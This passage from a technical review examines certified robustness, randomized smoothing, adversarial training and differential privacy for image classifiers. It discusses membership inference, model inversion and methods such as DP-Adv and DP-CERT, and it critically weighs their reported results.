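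*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys ten years of work on such networks. The usual complaint was that they did badly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled them to more than a billion parameters and improved on the best earlier ImageNet results by 8% for L2 changes of 1 and by 3% for changes of 36/255, using a separately tuned model for each size of change. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, deeper and wider networks kept improving, which suggests that earlier networks did badly partly because they were too small.

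*LiST* explains that a model's certified accuracy is a lower bound on its true robust accuracy, because a certificate may fail to cover a robust prediction. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because the attack may miss an adversarial example. On text, the gap between the two can be very wide. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested small sequence models by tracking the range of values that each layer could produce. When an attacker could replace words with synonyms, the method certified none of the predictions of normally trained models. Attacks left about 50% accuracy, so the true figure could be anywhere between zero and about 50%. The paper also notes that its proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their numbers.

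### Whether a certificate makes a model secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates do not yet provide security. A certificate measures the distance from an input to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. It does not show that the prediction is right or that nobody has tampered with the input.

An adversarial example can therefore have its own certificate. Suppose an unmodified image is 0.35 away from the nearest change of class. An attacker who moves the image by 0.9 may reach a point on the other side that is 0.55 away from the boundary. The wrong answer could then have a larger certificate than the right one had. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help the attacker narrow the search, since they reveal where adversarial examples cannot be. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the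 model.

The certificate may also cover the wrong kind of change. Rotating an image slightly can produce a large L2 change that a person would hardly notice. An L2 radius also allows only a small shift per value when every value changes. On an ImageNet picture, a radius of 0.5 covers shifts of up to 0.0013 in every value, a third of one brightness level out of 255. Covering a shift of 8/255 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images would take an L2 radius of 1.74. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in PixelDP. To match earlier certified defences on MNIST, which covered L-infinity changes of 0.1, they would need an L2 certificate of 2.8, about ten times what they could achieve.

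Higher resolution does not increase the certified shift per pixel. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise, so an image with twice the height and width can tolerate twice the σ, and Cohen and colleagues show that its certified L2 radius doubles. But shifting every pixel value by a given amount also produces an L2 change twice as large in the bigger image.

A certificate can still rule out a successful attack if the defender knows how far an attacker could have moved the image. If an image is certified to a radius of 0.5 and nobody could have moved it by more than 0.3, the original lies inside the certified region and has the same predicted class. The prediction may still be wrong, but then the model was also wrong about the original. Cullen and colleagues accept that this guarantee holds against an attacker with a known limit. The disagreement is over whether defenders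 know that limit, and outside a benchmark they usually don't.

Certificates can also help a system decide which predictions to act on and which images to pass to a person. Lecuyer and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, keeping only predictions with a certified radius above 0.05. More than 60% of images qualified, and under attacks with L2 limits of up to 1.1, these predictions were up to ten percentage points more accurate than those of a leading network trained on adversarial examples. The result is encouraging but not a guarantee, because most of those attacks were far larger than the certified radius. The Carlini-Wagner attack also looks for the smallest change that works, so its examples tend to lie near the decision boundary, where certified radii are small. An attacker who wanted a certified wrong answer could make a larger change.

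Cullen and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a partial improvement is still an improvement. They reply that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defences, which could leave them worse off. The second is that certification is still a research field for specialists, who know its limits. They reply that managers and customers will hear about the guarantees without the conditions. Both replies are predictions about how people will behave, and the paper offers no experiment to support them. The mathematical limits it describes hold whether or not those predictions are right.

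### Using a certificate to hide details of an input

If every image near x gets the same label, no one can tell from the label which of those images someone submitted. In January 2026, Jin and colleagues used this observation to define privacy for the person whose data go into a query. An input x has (R, α)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α, every input within distance R of x gets the same prediction as x. A randomized smoothing certificate of radius R provides this guarantee, with α as its failure probability.

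Suppose an observer knows that the input was either x or a particular neighbour within distance R, each with probability 1/2. Jin and colleagues prove that an observer who sees the label can guess the input correctly with probability at most 1/2 + α/2, which is 50.5% when α = 0.01. If the certificate is valid, both inputs give the same label, so the observer is right half the time. If it is invalid, the observer is, at best, always right.

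A test of the idea used 100,000 insurance records and a classifier that marks people as high-risk. The attacker knows that someone received the high-risk label, and everything else about them except their age, and tries different ages to find the youngest that still gives the same label. The possible ages range from that age to 60. Without protection, the median length of this range was 23.5 years. The table gives the results with 5,000 noisy copies per query.

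| Noise σ | Median age range | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 23.5 years | 100% |
| 0.6 | 27.7 years | 92.9% |
| 1.0 | 30.0 years | 84.2% |

The attacker's uncertainty grew by about a quarter, but accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. With σ = 0.1, the range was no wider than without protection. Increasing the number of noisy copies improved both privacy and accuracy, because it brought the majority vote closer to the ideal smoothed classifier.

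Robust Privacy covers only inputs that receive a certificate, whereas differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets. Any classifier that uses more than one class has inputs near a decision boundary, where the label distinguishes an input from some of its neighbours. Robust Privacy also does not hide the label itself, which may be the most sensitive fact.

In the same paper's comparison with DP-SGD on reconstructing faces, noise at prediction time protected much better at equal accuracy. But the DP-SGD models had ε values between 3.25 million and 115 million, so their formal guarantee was meaningless. Jin and colleagues argue that a strict ε would have made the classifier too inaccurate to use. That may be true, but it means the experiment did not test DP-SGD with a useful guarantee. Their own defence returned a majority vote for every query without checking for a certificate,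 so its success there was also shown by experiment rather than proven.

Robust Privacy does not stop someone from copying the model. In a test on CIFAR-10, an attacker trained a student model on the labels that a smoothed classifier returned for many queries. More noise made the student less accurate, but it also made the smoothed classifier less accurate. The student can still learn the broad pattern of answers because hiding small differences around each input leaves that pattern intact.

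The definition also leaves training records unprotected, because it compares two inputs rather than two training sets. If a hospital uses a smoothed classifier, a certificate can hide the exact blood pressure of a patient whose data a doctor submits today, but it doesn't limit what the classifier reveals about the patients in its training data. The smoothing is also separate from the model's parameters, so anyone who obtains the parameters can run the base classifier without noise and use its confidence scores for membership inference.

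## Adversarial training and its effect on privacy

Randomized smoothing adds its noise at prediction time. Adversarial training instead builds robustness into the weights, by training the model on inputs that an attacker could have altered. Ordinary training looks for parameters with a low average loss, while adversarial training looks for parameters with a low average worst-case loss:

min over θ of (1/N) · Σᵢ max L(θ, x′ᵢ, yᵢ), where the maximum covers every x′ᵢ with ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ r

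The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is a weight update, so each training step has two parts:

1. With the weights held fixed, run an attack such as PGD on every record in the batch to find an altered copy with a high loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered copies with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

The search for adversarial examples starts again at every training update because the weights have changed. With ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), one update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one. PGD finds a high loss but not always the highest, so training against it gives no formal guarantee of robustness.

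### Why robust training can expose records

The linear classifier with 784 weights of +1 or −1 shows how adversarial training can increase a record's influence on the model. Suppose an image scores 7.84 in favour of the correct class. Its logistic loss is about 0.0004, so ordinary training barely adjusts the weights for it. Adversarial training uses the worst altered copy, which for r = 0.01 scores zero and has a loss of 0.69. The size of the loss's derivative with respect to the score rises from about 0.0004 to 0.5, so the record continues to affect the weights.

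*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) gives a similar explanation for deep networks. Adversarial training makes predictions steady around each training record, so each record influences a whole region of inputs. That steadiness often does not carry over to new inputs. A CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD at r = 8/255 withstood the attack on 96% of its training images but only 47% of test images.

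They also measured the influence of single records directly. They removed 60 training images in groups of ten, retrained the network after each removal, and compared its confidence on the removed images before and after. The confidence changed more with adversarial training than with ordinary training.

### Membership inference against six defences

Song and colleagues then ran membership inference against six defences. Three of them train the network on altered copies of the images. PGD adversarial training uses only the copies, a distributional version replaces the limit r with a penalty on distance, and a difference-based version keeps the original image and penalizes any change in the prediction. The other three, called "verifiable" defences, calculate an upper limit on the loss over all allowed changes and train the network to lower it.

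The basic attack classifies a record as a training member when the network's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. Song and colleagues added two attacks designed for robust networks. One alters the image with PGD and applies the threshold to the altered copy. The other uses the lowest confidence the verification method allows. Half of the records tested were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, which favours the attacker.

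The table gives the accuracy of the best of these attacks on each network. Yale Face is a set of photographs of 38 people.

| Training | Yale Face, r = 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST, r = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, r = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| PGD adversarial training | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.7% |
| Distributional | 64.1% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Difference-based | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
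| Verifiable: duality | 64.5% | 50.6% | not tested |
| Verifiable: abstract interpretation | 67.1% | 50.8% | not tested |
| Verifiable: interval bounds | 76.1% | 52.7% | not tested |

On CIFAR-10, most of the leakage comes from robustness that does not generalize. An attacker who answers "member" whenever the PGD-trained network classifies the original image correctly would be right 56.4% of the time. If the attacker first altered the image with PGD and answered "member" whenever the network still classified it correctly, that would rise to 74.7%, almost as good as the best threshold attack. Leakage grew with the strength of the training, from 66.5% at r = 2/255 to 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255.

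On Fashion-MNIST, the three verifiable defences reduced leakage, although the study concludes that all six defences increase it and Cresswell repeats that conclusion. Song and colleagues attribute the reduction to poor fit, since those networks classified only 75% to 90% of their own training images correctly. To test this explanation, they trained a network with the duality-based defence on a fifth of CIFAR-10, a set small enough for the network to fit. The attack was right 71.5% of the time without the defence and 78.5% with it at r = 0.75/255. At r = 1.5/255, where the network fitted the training images less well, the attack was right 72.7% of the time.

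A network can, however, become more robust without leaking more about its training data. Song and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the network's scores for altered images statistically similar to its scores for the originals. On Fashion-MNIST, this raised the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy from 68.1% to 78.7% and lowered the best privacy attack's accuracy from 64.5% to 51.5%. This network was far more robust than the ordinary one and leaked less, but its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 87.0% compared with 92.2%. On Yale Face, the penalty also improved robustness, but the privacy attack was still right 63.1% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the ordinary network.

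The defence does not have to involve altered copies to increase leakage. Song and colleagues report higher membership inference accuracy for PixelDP too.

### Later membership tests

Thakkar and colleagues used the threshold attack again in 2024, on smaller networks, and found that leakage depends on how long training lasts. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network leaked more and more over 200 passes through the data, and leaked more than the undefended network after about 100. On Fashion-MNIST, it leaked less than the undefended network throughout. They point out that it had not yet begun to overfit on Fashion-MNIST.

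Threshold attacks are weak by current standards. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) describes LiRA as the strongest membership attack, but no published study appears to have tested the six defences with it. The accuracies from 2019 are also averages, so they do not show how many members an attacker could identify with few false positives, or how much accuracy differs between classes. When Song and colleagues gave a small attack network nine altered copies of each CIFAR-10 image, one aimed at each wrong class, its accuracy ranged from 68.9% for one class to 90.6% for another.

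A stronger attack might not find more leakage in every robust network. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that standard measures against overfitting greatly reduce LiRA's advantage without lowering accuracy. That study did not concern adversarial training, but overfitting also causes much of the leakage in the 2019 results. Running LiRA on networks trained with and without Song and colleagues' added penalty would show how much leakage remains when robustness generalizes well.

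### Reconstructing faces from robust features

Robustness also affects model inversion, the attack that reconstructs a class, such as one person's face, from a trained classifier. Many defences against it try to weaken the statistical link between the training images and the network. In July 2026, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, argued that this is not why they work. They counted an attack as successful when a separate network recognized the reconstructed face as the right person. Three of their experiments challenge the usual explanation:

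- **Lowering the measured link did not help.** A defence called BiDO reduced the attack's success from 88.2% to 78.0% without lowering the usual measure of dependence. Stronger settings cut that measure from 73.7 to 2.2 in the first layer tested, but the attack's success rose to 81.5%.
- **Memorization did not expose faces.** A network trained on randomly shuffled labels learned 99.6% of them by heart, yet the reconstructions failed.
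- **Hiding most of each image did not help much.** When the researchers deleted 97.8% of the pixels before training, the attack still succeeded 59.2% of the time. It succeeded 63.4% of the time against a network of similar accuracy trained on whole images.

Their alternative explanation concerns non-robust features, which are patterns that help a network classify new images correctly but that people cannot see and tiny changes to the image can destroy. A network that relies on them can recognize a person without storing much that looks like the person's face.

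Torp and colleagues compared 18 networks, some undefended and some with one of three defences meant to weaken the link to the training data. A linear formula based on clean accuracy and robust accuracy at three perturbation sizes accounted for about 93% of the variation in the privacy attack's success. Networks that leaked less about their training data were generally easier to fool. But all three perturbation sizes were smaller than 1/255, because at 8/255 almost every prediction failed. There were also exceptions, such as the MID defence on CelebA, which lowered the privacy attack's success and raised robust accuracy at the largest of the three sizes.

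Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that randomly assigned training methods to ten networks. The researchers trained half of them with the reverse of adversarial training. They altered a picture of one person until the network classified it as another, then trained the network to give that second answer, which rewards reliance on non-robust features. This reduced the attack's success from 84% to 6.5%. The networks trained this way were also more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

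The experiment shows that making a face classifier more fragile can protect it against inversion. It did not test whether ordinary adversarial training, which makes a classifier more robust, also makes it more vulnerable to inversion. The title's reference to training data privacy is also too broad. The network with shuffled labels resisted inversion, but an attacker who knew a record's shuffled label could tell almost perfectly whether the record was in the training set, because the network gave that label for 99.6% of its training images and would rarely do so for others. Protection against inversion therefore cannot replace differential privacy.

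### Adversarial training inside DP-SGD

In 2021, Bu, Li and Zhao proposed DP-Adv, which replaces each record in a DP-SGD batch with one altered copy. The algorithm uses the current weights θ to search for a copy x′ᵢ within distance r of the record, then computes the gradient on that copy. The sampling, clipping and noise are the same as in ordinary DP-SGD.

Reviewers of the 2021 paper objected that this search is not private. Thakkar and colleagues share this concern and describe the method as lacking a formal guarantee. The search does use the private record without noise, and nobody could safely publish the altered copy. But the algorithm never releases it. If A is the search procedure, what enters the sum is

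ḡᵢ = clip( ∇_θ L(θ, A(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ), yᵢ), C )

Each adversarial example depends on one private record and the current weights. The weights come from earlier noisy steps, and the DP-SGD proof already assumes that an observer sees them all, as Nasr and colleagues note. For any fixed weights, adding or removing a record adds or removes one clipped gradient of length at most C. The noise hides a change of that size as it does in ordinary DP-SGD, so the same accountant gives the same ε.

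The privacy proof does not depend on how the gradient was computed. *Duet* (2019), a programming language that checks privacy proofs automatically, treats the gradient function as a black box and limits its influence by clipping its output. For example, an image might have the gradient (0, −0.5) and its altered copy (0, −50). With C = 1, clipping shortens the second to (0, −1). The record's influence on this step has doubled, but it is still within the limit that the noise was designed for. An audit could therefore find more leakage with DP-Adv than with ordinary DP-SGD, even though both have the same proved ε.

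Thakkar and colleagues raise a second objection, that a model trained on many altered copies of one record might reveal more about that record. DP-Adv does create many copies over a whole run, one for each batch that includes the record. But ordinary DP-SGD also uses a record many times, and the privacy accounting already includes the privacy loss from every step.

Their own defence of the method is less sound. They argue that altering the data first does not affect privacy because of post-processing, but that rule covers only computations on the output of a differentially private mechanism, and here the alteration is made to the input. The guarantee comes from clipping, and it requires each record to affect only one clipped gradient. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states this condition in its proof for DP-SGD.

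### When the privacy argument fails

The condition fails if the search for one altered copy uses other private records. Suppose the search moves each image towards the most similar private image of another class. Adding one image to a batch could then change the altered copy of every other image. In a batch of 1,000 that includes the added image, the other 999 clipped gradients could each reverse direction, a change of up to 2C each. The added image contributes up to C more, so the sum could change by up to 1,999C instead of C.

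Such a dependence can be hard to notice. Batch normalization, a common network layer, rescales internal values using averages over the whole batch, so it can make each copy depend on all the others. If an engineer searches with a second network trained on the same private data without noise, the copies also carry information from that network's training records into the gradients. Searching with a network trained only on public data avoids this problem.

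Cresswell warns that adding altered copies of records to DP-SGD requires careful privacy accounting. If an engineer makes ten copies of each record and clips each copy's gradient to a limit of C, the record can move the sum by 10C. A noise multiplier of 1 then protects only as well as 0.1 would without the copies. Averaging the ten gradients first and clipping the average restores the limit of C, but only if the average covers copies of a single record. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) points out that clipping a total over several records gives a different limit, 2C, for the whole total.

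### How private adversarial training performs

Thakkar and colleagues tested DP-Adv with a small convolutional network. They set ε = 1 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and ε = 3 for CIFAR-10, and limited L-infinity attacks to 0.25, 0.15 and 8/255 respectively. Each cell for adversarial training lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Dataset | DP-SGD, clean accuracy only | Adversarial training | DP-Adv |
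|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7% | 99.1%, 94.6% | 94.7%, 73.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.9% | 85.7%, 76.7% | 72.5%, 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.6% | 66.0%, 33.7% | 43.1%, 24.4% |

Privacy lowered robust accuracy on all three datasets, by 9 to 30 percentage points. The study does not report how the plain DP-SGD networks performed under attack, so the table does not show how much robustness the altered copies added.

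On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the membership attack did little better than guessing against both DP-SGD and DP-Adv. Thakkar and colleagues take this as evidence that the two are equally private, but the test is too weak to establish that. With equal numbers of members and non-members and a negligible δ, a guarantee of ε = 1 allows an attacker to be right up to 73% of the time, and ε = 3 allows up to 95%. A method could leak much more than DP-SGD and still look safe under a simple threshold attack. Thakkar and colleagues also attacked each class separately to test the objection about many copies of one record, but a class consists of different people's records. The clipping argument is better evidence for DP-Adv's privacy than either test.

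Theory partly explains the loss of robustness. *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (2022) analyzes both kinds of training on a simple two-class problem. Private training introduces an error that depends on the number of dimensions, which makes a robust model even harder to learn.

Pretrained features reduce the difficulty. Bu and Zhang combined adversarial training with DP-SGD on their pretrained CIFAR-10 model. They trained it against L-infinity changes of 2/255 and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. The first row is their earlier model, whose robustness came only from the choice of clipping norm and learning rate.

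| Training | Clean accuracy | r = 2/255 | r = 4/255 | r = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, ε = 2, tuning alone | 89.69% | 81.05% | 68.85% | 39.63% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2, adversarial training | 90.46% | 83.83% | 75.56% | 53.61% |
| Adversarial training without privacy | 93.42% | 89.07% | 83.07% | 66.99% |

At 4/255, adversarial training closed nearly half of the gap between the tuned private model and the non-private one, and it did not lower clean accuracy. Increasing ε to 8 helped only a little, raising robust accuracy at 4/255 to 78.62%.

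The results were different for L2 changes. Here Bu and Zhang trained new models against changes of length 0.25.

| Training | Clean accuracy | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, ε = 2, tuning alone | 89.69% | 82.12% | 71.99% | 46.30% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2, adversarial training | 91.07% | 82.69% | 70.54% | 38.57% |
| Adversarial training without privacy | 93.88% | 85.20% | 71.22% | 39.74% |

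Adversarial training barely improved the private model's robustness at the perturbation size it was meant for, and reduced it at larger sizes. At sizes 0.5 and 1.0, the private model with tuning alone was more robust than even the adversarially trained non-private model. Training settings may explain part of this. Judging by the listed values, the learning rate times the clipping threshold C was four times as large for the adversarially trained private model as for the tuned one, and in the earlier experiments larger updates were associated with higher clean accuracy and lower robustness.

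These figures measure resistance to one attack and give no guarantee against others. Bu and Zhang tested their tuned models with other gradient-based attacks, including APGD, but report only PGD results for the adversarially trained models, which were trained on the same kind of altered images. The listed PGD step size for the L-infinity tests, 0.1, is also several times the largest change in the table. If both are in the same units, every step went straight to the edge of the allowed range, and smaller steps might have caused the models to make more mistakes. The results also do not show whether the model trained against L-infinity changes would withstand L2 changes, rotations or an attack that uses only the model's decisions.

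## Models with both a privacy guarantee and a robustness certificate

Adversarial training can make a private model harder to fool, but it does not certify any prediction. Randomized smoothing does, and an engineer can apply it to a network trained with DP-SGD without any new mathematics. The certificate holds for any base network, and smoothing does not raise ε because it only post-processes the trained network.

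The certificates from this simple combination can be very weak. In *Augment then Smooth*, Wu, Ghomi and colleagues (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 network with DP-SGD at ε = 3. The network classified 89.74% of test images correctly without smoothing, but with smoothing only 3.3% of its predictions were both correct and provably stable against L2 changes of 0.25. A classifier that labelled every image "cat" would score about 10% on the same measure, since a tenth of the test images show cats.

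### Noisy copies and slow convergence

With smoothing noise of σ = 0.25, a certified radius of 0.25 requires the base network to classify at least 84% of the noisy copies correctly. Networks usually learn to do this by training on noisy images, and private training makes this harder for two reasons.

A noisy copy still shows most of the original record, so training on several copies could leak more about it. The privacy loss increases if the algorithm clips each copy's gradient separately. DP-SGD also already computes a gradient for every record, and Cresswell points out that adding copies drastically increases the time and memory this takes.

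Clipping and noise also slow down training, and every extra step adds to ε, so an engineer with a strict privacy limit may have to stop before the network has converged. Wu and colleagues argue that such a network often has large gradients with respect to its inputs, so small changes to an image can change its scores a lot.

### SecureSGD, StoBatch and TransDenoiser

Three earlier systems dealt with these problems by moving away from standard DP-SGD or adding parts to the network. SecureSGD, introduced in *Heterogeneous Gaussian Mechanism* (Phan, Vu and colleagues, 2019), trains with DP-SGD and adds Gaussian noise to the outputs of the first hidden layer. The hidden units whose outputs affect the loss most get the most noise. The robustness certificate is a version of PixelDP's, so the system has one ε for training records and a separate one for changes to the input. On MNIST, accuracy rose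 by about 30% as the privacy ε increased from 0.2 to 2.

SecureSGD's privacy proof has a gap. To decide how much noise each hidden unit gets, the method averages loss gradients over the whole private dataset, without adding noise to the result. The training algorithm then applies this noise pattern to every record, so one record can affect the clipped gradients of all the others, which the proof for DP-SGD does not allow. The paper describes the step as safe on the incorrect premise that the pattern is used only for the robustness certificate. Computing the pattern from public data, or giving every unit the same noise, would solve the problem.

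Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, introduced StoBatch, which adds Laplace noise to the training images and to a hidden layer of an autoencoder that learns features for the rest of the network. StoBatch makes its adversarial examples from the noisy images, so by the post-processing property they reveal no more than those images do. At prediction time, the robustness certificate combines the protection provided by the input noise and the hidden-layer noise. Each record stays in one fixed batch, so Phan and colleagues argue that ε does not accumulate over training steps.

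*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy and Adversarial Robustness* (Tang, 2021) describes TransDenoiser, which also appeared as a separate paper in 2022. TransDenoiser leaves an existing public classifier unchanged. It adds noise to the image, and a second network, the denoiser, removes the noise before the image goes to the classifier. Only the denoiser is trained on private data. Randomized smoothing certifies the robustness of the whole system.

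Tang's main idea is to count the noise in the images towards the amount required for privacy. The algorithm estimates how much noise the altered pixels already cause in the denoiser's gradient, and adds only enough to reach the required amount. It therefore adds much less noise, but the total varies with the private images. Tang argues that this is safe because the total never falls below the required level and outsiders cannot see the calculation. But a minimum level is not enough, because a difference in the amount of noise can itself reveal a record, as in the 2026 correction for averaged gradients.

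### How DP-CERT uses noisy copies

Wu and colleagues, who revised their paper in 2024, call their own method DP-CERT. It stays close to standard DP-SGD and needs no denoiser. For each record xᵢ in a batch B, the algorithm makes K altered copies. In the simplest variant, it does this by adding bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value. It then averages the gradients of the original and its copies, and clips the average:

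θ_new = θ − η · [ (1/|B|) · Σᵢ clip_C( (1/(K+1)) · Σⱼ ∇_θ L(θ, xᵢʲ, yᵢ) ) + (ρC/|B|) · ξ ]

Here j runs from 0 to K, and xᵢ⁰ is the original record. ρ is the noise multiplier, since σ already denotes the smoothing noise, and ξ is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

Suppose an image has one noisy copy (K = 1) and the clipping norm C is 1. If the original has the gradient (3, 4) and the copy has (1, −1), their average is (2, 1.5). This has length 2.5, so clipping shortens it to (0.8, 0.6). With 100 copies, the image and its copies would still contribute one vector of length at most 1, so the usual accountant gives the same ε as for DP-SGD without copies.

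Clipping each copy's gradient before averaging would also keep the contribution within C. Averaging first helps learning, though, because differences between the copies' gradients cancel before clipping discards information about length. De and others introduced this kind of averaging in 2022 to train private networks on images altered in ordinary ways, without aiming at robustness.

Unlike TransDenoiser, Wu and colleagues' method does not count the noise in the copies towards privacy. Doing so would require limiting the length of every image, which would reduce accuracy. The average also includes the original image, which has no noise. As written, the formula divides by the actual batch size, so the 2026 correction applies to the stated ε.

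The paper tests four variants:

- **DP-Gaussian** trains on the original images and noisy copies.
- **DP-SmoothAdv** replaces the random copies with ones that an attack has altered to raise the smoothed classifier's loss.
- **DP-Stability** uses noisy copies and adds a penalty when the network's predictions for them differ from its prediction for the original.
- **DP-MACER** uses noisy copies and adds a penalty for small certified radii.

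As in DP-Adv, the penalties and attacks use only one record and the current weights, so the privacy proof still holds.

### Certified accuracy at ε = 3

For CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they trained a four-layer network from scratch. All the private networks have ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which limits a membership attacker with a 1% false-positive rate to a true-positive rate of about 20%.

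The table shows results for σ = 0.25. Each cell gives clean accuracy without smoothing, then certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.25.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.14%, 83.6% | 89.28%, 55.5% | 94.79%, 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 98.13%, 88.3% | 85.87%, 53.2% | 89.74%, 3.3% |
| DP-Gaussian | 98.13%, 95.7% | 84.76%, 75.8% | 87.61%, 41.8% |
| DP-SmoothAdv | 98.08%, 96.0% | 83.97%, 75.9% | 87.89%, 44.3% |
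| DP-Stability | 97.86%, 95.9% | 84.19%, 75.7% | 88.53%, 41.6% |
| DP-MACER | 98.13%, 95.6% | 84.79%, 75.8% | 87.52%, 41.7% |

On CIFAR-10, DP-SmoothAdv's certified accuracy was 41 percentage points higher than plain DP-SGD's, and its clean accuracy was less than two points lower. But clean accuracy was measured on the base network, and a developer who wants the certificates has to run the smoothed version, which may be less accurate on unaltered images.

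On MNIST, raising the smoothing noise from σ = 0.25 to σ = 0.5 widened the gap in certified accuracy between plain DP-SGD, which fell from 88.3% to 50.0%, and DP-Gaussian, which fell only from 95.7% to 94.7%. DP-Gaussian's average certified radius, with wrong answers counted as zero, rose from 0.735 to 1.246. On CIFAR-10, the extra noise raised DP-Gaussian's average radius only from 0.246 to 0.288 and lowered its certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 41.8% to 35.5%.

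Plain DP-SGD scored higher than ordinary training on MNIST, with 88.3% versus 83.6% at σ = 0.25 and 50.0% versus 31.8% at σ = 0.5. Wu and colleagues correctly conclude that private training does not always weaken certificates, but the advantage disappeared at σ = 1, and on Fashion-MNIST plain DP-SGD did slightly worse at every noise level. On CIFAR-10, neither network beat a classifier that always predicts "cat", so the difference between 9.5% and 3.3% means little.

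The variants performed so similarly that Wu and colleagues recommend those that need less computation. They advise against DP-SmoothAdv, which has to run an attack on every training image. They prefer DP-Gaussian for training from scratch and DP-Stability for fine-tuning. DP-Stability had the highest clean accuracy of the four on CIFAR-10. The main experiments used two copies per image for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Using more than two gained little on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

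### Why plain DP-SGD leaves some inputs without a certificate

To find out why the networks differ, Wu and colleagues measured three things for each test image:

1. The length of the loss's gradient with respect to the image.
2. The largest curvature of the loss around the image.
3. The local Lipschitz constant, meaning the most that the network's internal features change per unit of change in the image. PGD searches for the change with the largest effect.

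On MNIST, most images had much smaller gradients under DP-SGD than under ordinary training. But the DP-SGD network also had a second group of images with very large gradients. These images may be easy to attack, but an average over the test set would hide them.

Wu and colleagues suggest that clipping causes the split. In ordinary training, a rare or difficult image has a large gradient, so it strongly influences the update. Clipping shortens that gradient to the same length as many others, and the network may never learn the image properly. A variant of DP-SGD that gives difficult records more weight reduced the problem slightly, which fits this explanation, but it did not consistently raise certified accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST at σ = 0.25, it certified 49.0% of images, compared with 53.2% for plain DP-SGD.

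Training on noisy copies moved the whole distribution towards smaller gradients. With σ = 0.5, many MNIST images had no certificate under the ordinary and plain DP-SGD networks, while DP-Gaussian certified most images to a radius above 1.0. Its most common radius was about 1.6, the largest the test could certify with 10,000 noisy copies per image.

In every network, images with larger certified radii tended to have lower values on all three measures. However, the gradient alone is not a reliable guide to certified robustness. DP-Stability had much larger gradients than the other three variants but nearly the same certified accuracy, and its local Lipschitz constants were lower. Wu and colleagues found that these constants tracked the certified radius more closely than gradients or curvature did. DP-Stability also withstood FGSM best, although FGSM is a single-step attack and therefore a weak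 test.

### Problems with the comparisons

The comparison with earlier systems is less certain than the one with plain DP-SGD. Wu and colleagues copied the results for SecureSGD, StoBatch and TransDenoiser from the 2022 TransDenoiser paper because the available code was incompatible with theirs. TransDenoiser used VGG16, an older and much larger image network, with a denoiser in front, while DP-CERT used a modern vision transformer. Part of the gain may come from the choice of network.

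The privacy levels may differ too. Wu and colleagues state ε = 3 for every private method, but Tang's dissertation reports TransDenoiser's certified accuracy at ε = 1. If the 2022 figures also used ε = 1, the earlier systems met a stricter privacy guarantee.

The size of the gain is also unclear. The abstract of *Augment then Smooth* gives an increase of up to 2.5 times over the leading earlier method, but the body describes DP-CERT as over 250% better than TransDenoiser at a radius of 0.7. If TransDenoiser certified 10% of images, DP-CERT would certify 25% by the first figure and more than 35% by the second. The paper plots this comparison only as a relative gain, which can be large even when few more images are certified, if the baseline is low.

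The settings may also have made the plain DP-SGD baseline less robust than it could have been. They came from earlier work on accurate private training, and Bu and Zhang's experiments showed that settings chosen for clean accuracy can make a private network much more vulnerable to attacks. Those experiments did not measure certified radii, so it is uncertain how much retuning would improve the baseline. Training on noisy copies would probably still do much better on CIFAR-10, where it certified more than ten times as many images as the baseline.

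### What privacy costs in certified accuracy

Comparing DP-Gaussian with the ordinary network in the table does not measure how much privacy lowers certified accuracy, because the ordinary network never trained on noisy images. Its clean accuracy is the same at every value of σ. DP-Gaussian's lead of 32 percentage points on CIFAR-10 reflects the benefit of noisy training and is not evidence that privacy can be added without lowering accuracy. Measuring the effect of privacy would require fine-tuning the same transformer on the same noisy images, once with clipping and privacy noise and once without.

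Tang compared TransDenoiser with a version trained on noisy images without any privacy protection, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, and ε = 1 for the private versions. Their certified accuracy was similar. On its own, this result suggests that adding privacy protection reduced certified accuracy very little.

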